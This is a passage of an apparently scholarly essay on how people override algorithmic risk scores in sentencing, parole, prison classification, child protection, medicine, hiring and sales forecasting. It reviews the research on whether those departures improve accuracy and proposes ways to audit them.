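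The measure can also miss inconsistency. Suppose one judge always starts 10% above the arithmetic figure, while another starts 20% above it half the time and 20% below it the other half, for no good reason. The first judge looks harsh, while the second looks normal because the deviations average zero, even though the second treats defendants more arbitrarily. A court that adopts the measure should look at the spread of each judge's deviations as well as the average.

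Cheng, Ri and Chengchen (2025), in *Judges' characteristics and sentencing in Hong Kong*, found that older judges generally gave harsher sentences but were more lenient toward older defendants. A defendant's age can be a proper reason for mercy, for instance if the defendant is frail, but the judge's age should not affect the sentence, and no guideline would permit it to.

Repeating the Hong Kong calculation today would require new figures. Kwong (2025) reports in *Drug sentencing guidelines revised* that the Court of Appeal has given judges more room in cases involving large quantities of heroin, cocaine or ice (crystal methamphetamine), because the old guidelines crowded sentences together at the top. A judge who sentenced as before could therefore have a different percentage deviation now.

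### American federal judges after 2005

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the US Supreme Court made the previously binding federal sentencing guidelines advisory but left their ranges in place. Crystal Yang's 2014 study of federal sentencing used the random assignment of cases within a courthouse, which gives each judge a similar mix of defendants over time. It found that differences between judges had doubled after the ruling. The study covers only the early years after *Booker*, so it cannot show whether the gap has since grown or narrowed.

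The random assignment makes this good evidence that a defendant's sentence came to depend more on the judge, but it does not show that sentences became worse. Suppose a just sentence for some offence is 36 months and the binding guidelines made every judge impose 60. If half the judges then drop to 40 months and the rest stay at 60, the average error falls from 24 months to 14, while the gap between judges rises from zero to 20 months. Defendants who still get 60 months can fairly complain of unequal treatment, but they are no worse off than before.

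Binding guidelines can also hide disagreement by moving power from judges to prosecutors, a criticism Cheng and colleagues note. If two prosecutors charge the same conduct differently and both judges follow the guidelines exactly, the defendants receive different sentences, but the judges will appear perfectly consistent in any measure based only on what happens after the charge.

### What the 2019 meta-analysis can show

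The studies from Virginia and Pennsylvania each cover one system. *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) combines 22 studies of what happened when agencies began to use risk tools for decisions before trial, at sentencing and about release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the pooled odds ratios as 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending, where 1 means no change. If half of all defendants were locked up without a tool, 0.63 would correspond to about 39% with one. If 30% reoffended without a tool, 0.85 would correspond to about 27% with one.

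These results look much better than Virginia's, with fewer people locked up and less crime, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Agencies often adopt risk tools as part of a wider effort to reduce their jail populations, so a simple comparison of the years before and after can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes. When Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies with a high risk of bias, the results were no longer statistically significant. They rated the strength of the evidence as low and could not tell how the tools affected racial disparities. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that risk tools affect racial groups differently, but also found few high-quality studies.

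The meta-analysis therefore supports only the claim that adopting a risk tool does not usually lead to more incarceration and might lead to less. It cannot show whether the resulting sentences were more just, because incarceration and reoffending rates do not measure what defendants deserved or whether mercy was warranted. It also cannot show whether departures helped, because the studies compare agencies with and without a tool, and each agency's result combines cases in which people followed the tool with cases in which they did not. The average could be the same whether judges ignored a good tool's advice or corrected a poor tool's mistakes.

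## Overrides in parole, prisons, child protection, medicine and hiring

Researchers in several fields outside the courtroom have studied overrides directly, rather than comparing agencies with and without a tool. They mostly found that overrides made decisions worse or no better. The main exception is a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff often made the right decision even though a software fault had given them the wrong score.

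### Federal probation officers

When someone begins federal probation or supervised release in the United States, an officer scores them on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). Its 15 items give a total from 0 to 18, which puts the person in one of four risk levels. An officer who disagrees with the level can propose another, which a supervisor must approve. Under federal policy, overrides should be rare. Officers may use them for four named groups, including people convicted of sex offences and people with severe mental illness. For anyone else, the officer has to write a full justification.

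Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, followed 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of those overrides raised it. Among the 27,480 people with an override, the number at the highest level rose from 33 to 17,001.

The researchers then compared how well the original and final levels ranked these people by their risk of a new arrest.

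| Ground for the override | People | AUC of original level | AUC of final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's own judgement | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The loss was largest for sex offences because officers moved 93% of that group into the highest level, so the levels no longer distinguished between most of its members. Under the original levels, the rearrest rate in this group had risen from 6.5% for people at low risk to 25% for those at moderate risk. Overrides based on the officer's own judgement also made the ranking worse, but by less.

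Closer supervision might have prevented some arrests, which would make a correct override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation partly because the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both sets of levels. But the two rates have to be equal, since they describe the same people and the same arrests. An earlier study of the PCRA, which Cohen and colleagues summarise, is better evidence against the explanation. It found that people with an override had new arrests about as often as others with the same original level. If officers had picked out unusually risky people, closer supervision would have had to cancel the extra risk almost exactly. More likely, most of the overrides had little to do with the risk of arrest.

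Officers may also have been trying to prevent sexual offences in particular, which do far more harm than most of the crimes that count as a rearrest. An officer with that aim might supervise someone closely even if the chance of any arrest is low. This judgement about how much harm to risk could justify some overrides, but moving nearly everyone to the top level still leaves officers unable to tell which of them need the most attention. There is also some evidence that overrides predict sexual offences badly. Cohen and colleagues cite a Canadian study of 388 young people, by Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in which every override went upward and the final levels were worse than the original levels at predicting violent, non-violent and sexual reoffending.

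The officers' written reasons suggest that they often counted the same fact twice. Officers cited substance abuse, the most common reason, in 25% of the discretionary overrides with a recorded reason, and criminal history in nearly 10%. The PCRA already scores both. An officer may know something about a person's drug use that the score misses, such as a relapse last week, but an entry of "substance abuse" does not show whether that was the reason.

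### The same result with other risk tools

Canadian probation and prison staff use the Level of Service inventories, which add up facts about a person's record and circumstances and convert the total into a risk level that staff may override. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) examined 40,539 cases in Ontario. Staff had overridden the level in 15.4% of them and raised it in 94.1% of those overrides. The final levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) found the same loss of accuracy in a Canadian sample, where staff overrode the level for 35% of people convicted of sex offences and 15% of others.

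Excessive caution among staff can't fully explain why overrides fail. In another Canadian sample that Cohen and colleagues describe, staff lowered the level in 144 cases and raised it in only 93, and accuracy still fell. A study of more than 11,000 young people in Ohio found a fall in accuracy too small to distinguish from chance. The smallest study concerns Static-99, the ten-item tool for sexual offending. According to *Utilization and implications of the Static-99 in practice* (2012), clinicians adjusted the rating in 30 cases, and the adjusted ratings predicted less accurately than the originals.

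*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) is the broadest summary, covering 21 studies of eight tools. In the studies that analysed overridden people separately, the average AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. Some individual overrides may still have been right, even though the average fell.

Official figures also miss some overrides. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people, most of them in Virginia, who worked with pretrial risk tools. Officers there can formally override a recommendation by giving the court a written reason. They can also influence the score while filling in the form, which leaves no record of an override. One item asks whether the defendant is employed, which the training defines as working at least 20 hours a week. One officer counted work for which the defendant paid no tax, reasoning that the item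 was really about structured use of time. That may be a sensible reading, but another officer might score the same defendant differently. Someone who studied only formal overrides would treat both scores as the tool's own estimate.

### Georgia's parole officers

The most favourable study of parole comes from Georgia. An algorithm there gives each person on parole a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 5 lead to standard supervision, 6 to 8 to high supervision, and 9 or 10 to specialised supervision, the strictest kind. Parole officers can choose a different level.

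Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cutoff. Officers had raised the level set by the algorithm for 15% of them and lowered it for 11%. Within three years, 62% of the people whose officer followed the algorithm were rearrested, compared with 55% of those whose level was raised and 63% of those whose level was lowered. Raising the level was associated with a rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower, depending on how the study adjusted for differences between the groups. Lowering it made no clear difference, and in the most fully adjusted comparison the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about one.

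If these differences are effects of the overrides, officers prevented arrests by watching some parolees more closely and saved time by watching others less closely, with no detectable increase in crime. But the evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the study's main estimates compare parolees whose supervision level the officer changed with those whose level the officer left alone, and officers did not choose whom to override at random. Assamidanov and Powell say that the agency assigned officers to parolees at random, so they could have run a strong test by comparing parolees who happened to get a strict officer with those who happened to get a lenient one.

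The researchers argue that this problem, if anything, makes their estimate of the benefit too low. Officers tended to raise the level for people who seemed dangerous, so this group would be expected to have more arrests, yet it had fewer. But the group had more past arrests for violence and fewer for drugs and property crime than people whose officer followed the algorithm, and the study counts an arrest for any felony or misdemeanour. When the researchers adjusted for criminal history, the estimated benefit shrank from 8.0 points to 6.0, so the people whose level officers raised had records that predicted fewer arrests. Also adjusting for parole conditions brought the estimate back up to 6.6. Differences missing from the records could explain more of the gap.

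Even a real benefit might come from closer supervision rather than from the officers' judgement. If closer supervision reduces arrests for most people, raising the supervision level of a randomly chosen group would reduce them too. To credit the officers' judgement, a study would have to show that the people they chose benefited more from closer supervision than others with the same score.

A parole board decides at an earlier stage whether to release someone at all. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* compares the New York State Parole Board's choices with predictions of arrest within three years. It concludes that the board could have more than doubled its releases without raising the arrest rate. The finding concerns the board's unaided judgement, since the board was not overriding this algorithm. It also depends on predicting how people who stayed in prison would have behaved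 if released, which is the selective labels problem again.

### Security ratings in Canadian prisons

Canada's federal prisons use the Custody Rating Scale to recommend minimum, medium or maximum security for each new prisoner. Five of its items, such as past incidents and escapes, concern likely behaviour in prison, and seven, such as the present offence and sentence length, concern public safety. A parole officer considers the result, makes a separate assessment and recommends a level, and the head of the institution usually makes the final decision. The level matters for release as well as daily life, because people who start in minimum security are more likely to get parole when they first become eligible.

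The Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) reports that staff overrode the scale in 30% of assessments between April 2018 and December 2021, almost half of the time to a higher level. The rates differed by race and sex:

| Override | Indigenous | Non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| Women rated minimum, moved up | 53% | 27% |
| Men rated minimum, moved up | 46% | 33% |
| People rated medium, moved down | 10% | 19% |

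For Black prisoners, by contrast, most overrides lowered the level. Canadian law lets staff consider an Indigenous person's social history, such as the effects of family separation, but not use it to raise the assessed risk. The auditors selected 20 files in which staff had raised an Indigenous prisoner's level. In none of them had staff considered whether a culturally appropriate option, such as a healing lodge, could reduce the risk, although the policy required it. A manager had to approve each override, but this evidently did not ensure that staff followed the policy.

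Correctional Service of Canada's own research seems to contradict the audit. *Concordance Between the Custody Rating Scale (CRS) and Offender Security Level (OSL)* (2023) covers 23,007 men who began new sentences between 2013 and 2019. It found that overrides were more likely to lower the security level of Indigenous and Black men than of white men, and less likely to raise it, which somewhat reduced racial disparities. The scale placed 21% of Indigenous men and 11% of white men in maximum security. After overrides, the figures were 12% and 7%.

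The two findings cover different periods, but both can be true because they use different denominators. The scale rated 38% of white men and 19% of Indigenous men as minimum. In the audit, staff moved up 33% of non-Indigenous men and 46% of Indigenous men with that rating. If those rates applied here, with the non-Indigenous rate used for white men, staff would move up about 13 in every 100 white men and about 9 in every 100 Indigenous men. Indigenous men would be less likely to be moved up overall because fewer of them start with a minimum rating, even though they are more likely to be moved up than white men with the same rating. The audit's comparison is the better test of whether staff treat similar ratings alike. The prison service's comparison is more useful for seeing how many people of each group end up in each kind of prison.

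Whether overrides narrowed the racial gap in maximum security depends on the measure. They cut the difference between the shares of Black and white men placed there from 13 percentage points to 10, but Black men went from about 2.2 to about 2.4 times as likely as white men to be placed there.

Neither source shows whether the overrides were accurate. Staff might have had good evidence that the Indigenous prisoners they moved up were more dangerous than their ratings, or they might have applied a lower standard of proof. *Validation of the Custody Rating Scale for Black Men Offenders* (McKendy, Woodard and Keown, 2023) provides a partial test for one group. Among 1,813 Black men starting new sentences, the scale and the final level after overrides predicted misconduct in prison about equally well. Overrides therefore did not clearly improve accuracy, but they did not reduce it as they did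 in federal probation. The comparison is imperfect because a prisoner's level affects how closely staff watch him and how much opportunity he has for misconduct.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect should be investigated. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. It uses public records about everyone involved to predict whether a child will be reported again or removed from home, and screeners see the highest score for any child in the call. If the score for predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the screen marks the call for "mandatory" investigation, but a screener can still decline to refer it if a supervisor approves.

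Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs, often by recording a zero instead of a count, so screeners had seen wrong scores in some cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. They used 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

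Screeners did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after they started using it, but they chose different calls. Among calls whose correct score would trigger the mandatory mark, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

However, screeners did not follow the scores blindly. They investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake because of the fault. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. When the correct score made investigation mandatory, screeners were about equally likely to investigate the call whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

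The investigators' findings support the screeners' choices. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, and for 15% of the others. Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. The top group of scores was the only one in which they clearly investigated overestimated calls less often.

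The screeners probably did not have to detect the software fault to do this. They heard the call and could look up the same records the tool used. If the fault made the tool miss a family's earlier reports, a screener who opened the file would see them. The result therefore shows that people can compensate when a formula lacks information it should have had, but not that they can improve on a formula that works, because De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the size of each error against the tool's own corrected score.

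The recalculated scores may also reflect hindsight, because some inputs changed when the county learned more about the adults in a case after the call. If an investigation added facts that raised the recalculated score, the original score would seem too low, and the screeners would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores much less than the fault did.

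They suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners had full access to the records and had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also showed a score without an explanation, which may have encouraged them to read the file. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to look further. All the screeners worked under the same conditions, so the study can't show which ones mattered. Staff hired later, who have never worked without a score, may be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

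### Race in the screeners' decisions

De-Arteaga and colleagues found little change in racial disparities after screeners began using the tool. The investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among calls that should have been marked mandatory, the rate rose for both groups, slightly more for white children. They found no evidence that screeners were more willing to accept a high score for a Black child, which would have resembled the pattern in Kentucky's bail courts.

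Later research compared the screeners with the tool instead of with their own earlier decisions. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of calls and drew on interviews with the workers. It estimated that decisions based on the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates of Black and white children, compared with an actual gap of nine points. The workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits.

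A smaller gap does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions. If Black families have more contact with public agencies for reasons unrelated to danger, a score built on agency records will overstate the risk to their children, and the workers were right to discount the score. If the records reflect real differences in danger, some children who needed help may not have had an investigation. The effects on accuracy were more mixed than the effect on the gap.

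Riley contrasts the favourable findings from child protection with those from the courts, where overrides can put Black defendants at a disadvantage. Canadian prisons show both patterns, since overrides more often raised the security level of Indigenous prisoners with a minimum rating and mostly lowered the level of Black prisoners. The effect of discretion on racial disparities varies, so an agency cannot use another agency's results to tell how its own staff affect them.

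### Doctors and the risk of stroke

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots and strokes. Blood thinners prevent many of these strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors have used a score called CHADS2 to decide who should take them. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke. Guidelines based on it recommended a blood thinner for patients with two or more points, but the doctor and patient could decide otherwise.

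There is good reason to expect some departures from the score to be useful, because a doctor may know that a patient often falls or forgets to take pills, and the score counts neither. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, tested whether departures matched patients' needs. Medical records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received, so the researchers used randomised trials of blood thinners to estimate which kinds of patients benefit most. They then compared those estimates with the choices of doctors in the American health system for veterans.

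Doctors followed the guideline more closely after they first mentioned the score in their notes, but they still departed from it often, so ignorance of the guideline was only part of the problem. Measurable differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not explain these departures well, and the researchers estimated that stricter adherence would have prevented more strokes.

The doctors may have had good reasons that the data don't capture. If a patient's frailty appears in neither the trial data nor the records, a wise decision to withhold the drug looks like an error. Patients may also reasonably disagree about how much bleeding risk to accept. But private information could justify the departures in general only if it were common and largely unrelated to everything in the records.

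### Managers and job tests

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whom they liked. Many workers in these jobs left within months, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 15% longer.

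Managers sometimes hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. The researchers compared managers with similar pools of applicants and found that those who made more of these exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made the exceptions because interviews revealed something important, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

A second comparison supports this. When a firm later hired green applicants whom a manager had passed over, they tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. Managers might have accepted shorter stays in exchange for better work, but where firms recorded output, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions increased it.

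The result shows that these managers, on average, would have done better to make fewer exceptions, in jobs where a simple test predicts the main outcome fairly well. Interviews may still be useful. A firm hiring a research director, for example, has no such test and far fewer past cases from which to build one.

### Large and small changes to sales forecasts

Companies often use a statistical model to forecast demand for each product, then let a planner adjust the forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and compared the model's forecasts and the planners' with actual sales. The selective labels problem doesn't arise here, because the company learns what it sold whichever forecast it used.

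In three of the four companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which the researchers attribute to optimism.

Large changes probably help more because planners make them only when they know something specific. A planner who raises a forecast from 1,000 units to 1,600 may have just learned of a promotion that the model does not include. One who raises it to 1,030 may only feel that the number looks low. The earlier arithmetic for adjusting a risk score showed that a small change is worthwhile if it is even slightly more likely than not to be in the right direction. So if small changes do harm, planners can hardly tell which direction is right.

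Judging overrides by size alone would be a mistake in other fields. Federal probation officers made very large changes when they moved people rated low-risk who had sex offence convictions straight to the highest risk level, and those overrides reduced accuracy the most. The important factor seems to be the specific information that leads a planner to make a large change.

### Four conditions compared

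People who override an algorithmic estimate might do better if they have private information, learn how their decisions turn out, have incentives to be accurate and can see the estimate's errors. The table compares the fields on these four conditions. Few of the studies measured feedback or incentives, so those entries mostly describe how the jobs work.

| Field | Private information | Feedback | Incentives | Visible errors | Result of overriding |
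|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal probation | Contact with the person | New arrests, but only under the chosen level | Blame for crimes by people under light supervision | Few | Less accurate |
| Canadian prisons | Staff assessments | Misconduct, but only at the chosen level | Blame for escapes and violence | Few | About as accurate, for Black men |
| Child protection | The call | Results of investigations, little about other calls | Blame for missed abuse, but few investigators | Many, in the records | Offset many faulty scores |
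| Medicine | Examining and talking to the patient | Strokes and bleeding, but only under the chosen treatment | Possibly more blame for bleeding than for strokes | Few | More strokes |
| Hiring | Interviews | How long hires stay, nothing about most rejected applicants | Filling jobs quickly, personal liking | Few | Shorter stays |
| Sales forecasts | Promotions and customers' plans | Actual sales of every product | Pressure to be optimistic | Some | Large changes helped, small ones often hurt |

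*Visible errors* are the explanation with the most direct support. In Allegheny County, the same screeners in the same office treated correct and incorrect scores differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe research on Maryland sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to accept mistakenly low ones for violent offences. People may therefore catch errors in one direction better than in the other. The direction differed between the two places, as the Allegheny screeners did better with scores that were too low. The federal probation officers, by contrast, were overriding a tool that worked as designed, so they had fewer errors of this kind to find.

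*Private information* is necessary for good overrides, because someone who knows only what the formula knows can at best correct its weights. The skilled minority of bail judges seem to have beaten the algorithm by using facts it lacked, and the planners' large adjustments are consistent with this explanation. But private information is clearly not sufficient, since managers had interviews and probation officers had regular contact with the people they supervised, and both groups still did worse than the formula's estimates.

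*Incentives* may explain the direction of many overrides. Like bail judges, officers probably risk more blame for leniency than for caution. In Ontario, 94% of overrides raised the risk level, and in the federal system 99% did, as one would expect if officers feared blame. However, federal policy invited overrides for sex offences, so officers there may have been following instructions. None of these studies tested the effect of changing incentives, and the Canadian staff who mostly lowered risk levels lost accuracy too. The idea that better incentives would make overrides more accurate is therefore still conjecture.

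The case for *feedback* is weaker than its popularity suggests. No study here gave feedback to some workers and withheld it from others, so none can show how much it would help. The sales planners had the fastest and most complete feedback, but they still made small changes that did harm and raised forecasts too readily. Perhaps they never looked at their own record, or perhaps pressure from sales staff outweighed what they learned. It is still reasonable to think that people learn from their mistakes only if they hear about them, and most of these workers hear about half at best. For example, a manager sees a bad hire leave but never sees how well a rejected applicant would have done.

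## Auditing departures and revising the leeway

People who override an estimate rarely learn how all their decisions turned out, so an agency that wants to know whether departures help has to check them itself. It can start by examining the reason for a single departure, then review all its records in the same way.

### Five questions about a departure

Five questions separate a reasoned departure from an unexamined judgement:

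1. Did the judge state the ground?
2. Does the figure leave the ground out?
3. Does the ground bear on a lawful purpose of the decision?
4. Do judges apply it alike to like cases?
5. Has anyone checked it against results?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the departure is an unexamined judgement, though the judge is not always at fault. A judge can deal with the first three questions during the hearing, but only the court or agency has the records to answer the last two.

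Suppose sentencing guidelines that take risk into account recommend a year in jail for a burglar. One judge imposes probation because a drug treatment programme offered the defendant a place after staff filled in the guidelines worksheet. Another judge, in a similar case, imposes probation because the defendant wept and apologised in court. A third imposes two years because of four earlier burglaries, which the worksheet already includes.

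| Question | New treatment place | Visible remorse | Record already scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated? | Yes, if the judge names the programme | Often just the word "remorse" | Usually |
| Left out of the figure? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Lawful purpose? | Yes, preventing crime | Perhaps desert, less clearly risk | Yes, but the figure already serves it |
| Applied alike? | Depends partly on who gets places | Hard to tell | Easy to check |
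| Checked against results? | Possible | Possible for risk, not for desert | Yes, if the developers tested the score |

The treatment place does best, but impartial judges could still produce unequal results with it. If the programme takes only people with a fixed address, homeless defendants will get longer sentences for the same crime.

Remorse is harder to assess because the judge has to infer it. A defendant who speaks through an interpreter or is numb with fear may be as sorry as one who weeps. If the judge writes "repaid the victim before the arrest" instead of "remorseful", colleagues can recognise the same behaviour in later cases. The judge should also explain why remorse matters. It may mean that the offender deserves less punishment or is less likely to reoffend, and counting later crimes can test only the second belief.

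### Double counting

The simplest way to check whether a figure already includes a fact is to recalculate it without that fact. If removing the four burglaries lowers the recommendation from twelve months to seven, the burglaries had already added five months. The judge's two-year sentence therefore includes seventeen months for the burglaries, more than three times the worksheet's five.

A detail about the record can still add information that the worksheet leaves out. If the defendant committed all four burglaries on one night, or an appeal court has since quashed two of the convictions, the worksheet's count is misleading and the judge has a good reason to depart.

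Recalculation misses some double counting, because a formula can include a fact indirectly. Suppose 30% of unemployed offenders and 20% of employed offenders reoffend. The formula does not use employment, but it does use earlier convictions and missed appointments, which are more common among the unemployed. Among people with a score of 25%, the reoffending rates might be 26% for the unemployed and 24% for the employed. A judge who raises an unemployed defendant's risk from 25% to 30% because of the general statistics has added five percentage points when the score was only one point too low. An auditor should therefore test a ground for departure by comparing the reoffending rates of people with and without it who have the same score.

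### Virginia's departure records

Virginia publishes more about departures than most places, so its records are a good test of how far the five questions can be answered for many cases at once. Its overall concurrence rate was 81.4% in the year to June 2025, but according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, the rate was 63.3% in the Arlington circuit and 89.7% around Radford. Some circuits have more treatment programmes and other alternatives to jail, and a judge who uses them often will depart more often, so a low rate does not mean that a circuit's judges are careless.

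The concurrence rate also depends on what counts as following the guidelines. Judges ticked the box for remorse, responsibility or assistance in 17.8% of cases, and in just over half of those the sentence would otherwise have been a departure below the range. Without the box, the concurrence rate would have been about 72%. The rate was also around 80% before the box existed, so the share of sentences below the original range has probably grown even though the rate has stayed steady. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission thinks the guidelines still suit typical cases because departures below the range (9.6%) are nearly as common as those above it (9%). Without the box, departures below the range would have been about twice as common as those above it.

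The commission also tabulates judges' reasons for departing. The largest group consists of 727 sentences below the range for offences involving tightly controlled drugs such as heroin and cocaine. These were the most common entries:

| Entry | Cases | Share of the 727 |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 342 | 47% |
| Plea agreement or joint recommendation | 191 | 26% |
| Treatment, service or another alternative | 76 | 10% |
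| Progress or recovery | 39 | 5% |
| Cooperation with the police | 24 | 3% |
| Guidelines misunderstood or miscalculated | 21 | 3% |
| Problems with evidence or witnesses, or an old case | 21 | 3% |
| Remorse | 20 | 3% |

Nearly half of these departures have no recorded reason, although the law requires a written one for each. The annual report's main text gives a much lower figure, 337 of 1,677 below-range sentences across all offences, which cannot be right if the drug table alone lists 342 without reasons. Excluding burglary, the tables show no reason for about 45% of 1,606 below-range sentences. An auditor would have to settle which count is correct before drawing conclusions from the rest.

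The second most common entry, a plea agreement, explains how the sentence came about but not why it was low. The lawyers may have agreed on it because a witness had disappeared, or to avoid a trial.

The categories are also too broad to answer the second question. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* page explains that staff sort judges' reasons into general descriptions, with up to three for each case, and do not publish the exact wording. For homicide, the most common reason for going above the range was that the offence was "cruel, egregious, or caused death", cited in 30 of 86 cases. Every homicide causes a death, so a reader cannot tell whether the judge found the killing exceptional or counted the death twice. Judges cited an extensive criminal history or repeated criminal behaviour in 34 of the 162 traffic cases that went above the range. Some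 may have known details that the worksheet missed, while others may have counted the record again.

The tables cover only departures, so they cannot show whether judges apply a ground evenly. Suppose probation officers record before sentencing that 300 defendants have treatment places available. Judges depart for 90 of the 150 who have private lawyers but for only 45 of the 150 who have public defenders. The departure forms would show 135 sentences that cite treatment, all apparently well founded. To find the disparity, an auditor would also have to count the 165 defendants who had a place but got no departure.

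A reader also cannot tell whether the recorded reason was the real one. Virginia's judges sign the guidelines form after sentencing, and they may have staff fill in the page that records the sentence. A judge who decided within a minute of seeing the defendant can later pick a respectable reason from the standard list.

Even a judge's sincere account of their reasons may be wrong. Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues, in *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making* (1974), describe an experiment at a national conference on parole. Participants decided hypothetical cases, some of which came with a risk score. The researchers secretly gave different groups different scores for the same case. Participants' comments suggested that they would find such scores of little use, yet a different score seemed to change how long they would have kept the prisoner. Notes that judges write before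 they decide are better evidence of their reasons than explanations they write afterwards, but the notes may still omit influences the judges don't notice.

### An audit of 200 lenient departures

Virginia's tables do not show what happened to the people who received lenient sentences. A court could learn this from an audit. Suppose an auditor selects 200 people whom a tool rated at a 25% risk of reoffending within two years. The guidelines recommended jail for all of them, but the judges chose probation. Because all 200 stayed free, the auditor can see how each of them behaved. This would not be possible in an audit of people whom judges had jailed against the recommendation, because no one can observe what they would have done if free, a problem known as selective labels.

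| Ground | People | Expected to reoffend | Reoffended | Chance of a result at least this far off in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorse | 120 | 30 | 31 | 45% |
| Treatment place | 40 | 10 | 4 | 1.6% |
| No reason | 40 | 10 | 14 | 10% |

The last column is calculated as if everyone's true risk were 25%, so that only luck separated the results from the expected numbers. Altogether, 49 people reoffended, compared with the 50 the score predicted. An auditor who looked only at the total would conclude that the judges' reasons were unrelated to risk, and would miss the one ground that may have been related to it.

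The 120 people whom judges considered remorseful reoffended about as often as the score predicted, so the audit gives no reason to think that visible remorse lowers risk. It can't rule out an effect either, because the group's true reoffending rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 34%. The auditor would need about 560 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 25% to 20%.

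Remorse might still justify leniency, because a judge may think that someone who has faced up to a crime deserves less punishment, and a reoffending rate can't be evidence against that view. The judge should then give desert as the reason, and the court should check whether judges recognise remorse equally readily in defendants of different backgrounds. The audit also gives a rough idea of how much crime this leniency allowed, since the 31 people who reoffended would otherwise have spent part of the two years in jail, unable to commit new crimes in the community.

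The result for treatment is more promising. If the treatment places made no difference and everyone's risk was 25%, four or fewer of 40 people would reoffend in only about one audit in 60. But an auditor who checks many grounds should expect a few striking results by luck. With ten irrelevant grounds of 40 cases each, the chance that at least one would look this good is about 15%.

The result also depends on the score being well calibrated for this court. If people with this score really reoffended at a rate of 20%, the expected number of reoffenders in the treatment group would be eight, and four or fewer would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

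Even if the difference is real, it could be because treatment prevents crime or because people who find a place are already more determined to change. Either explanation could justify leniency for people who have places, but only the first would justify paying for more places. If an oversubscribed programme allocates places by lottery, the court can separate the two explanations by comparing applicants who won a place with those who did not.

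Chance alone would produce at least 14 reoffenders in the group without a stated reason about one time in ten, so that count is weak evidence that unexplained departures are riskier. The court should still act on these cases, because nobody can check whether the figure already accounted for an unstated reason, whether that reason was lawful, or whether other defendants got the same benefit.

### Testing whether people add information

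The audit tests particular grounds for departure. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) develops a more general test that needs no written reasons. It checks whether people's decisions contain any information about the outcome beyond what the recorded facts provide.

They write X for the recorded facts, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the person's decision, treated as a prediction. If the person adds nothing, then among cases with the same X, knowing Ŷ does not help to predict Y. In symbols, this is Y ⊥ Ŷ | X. The test looks for evidence against it in four steps:

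1. Match cases into pairs with identical, or nearly identical, recorded facts.
2. Count the errors in the person's actual decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap its two decisions if the coin lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.

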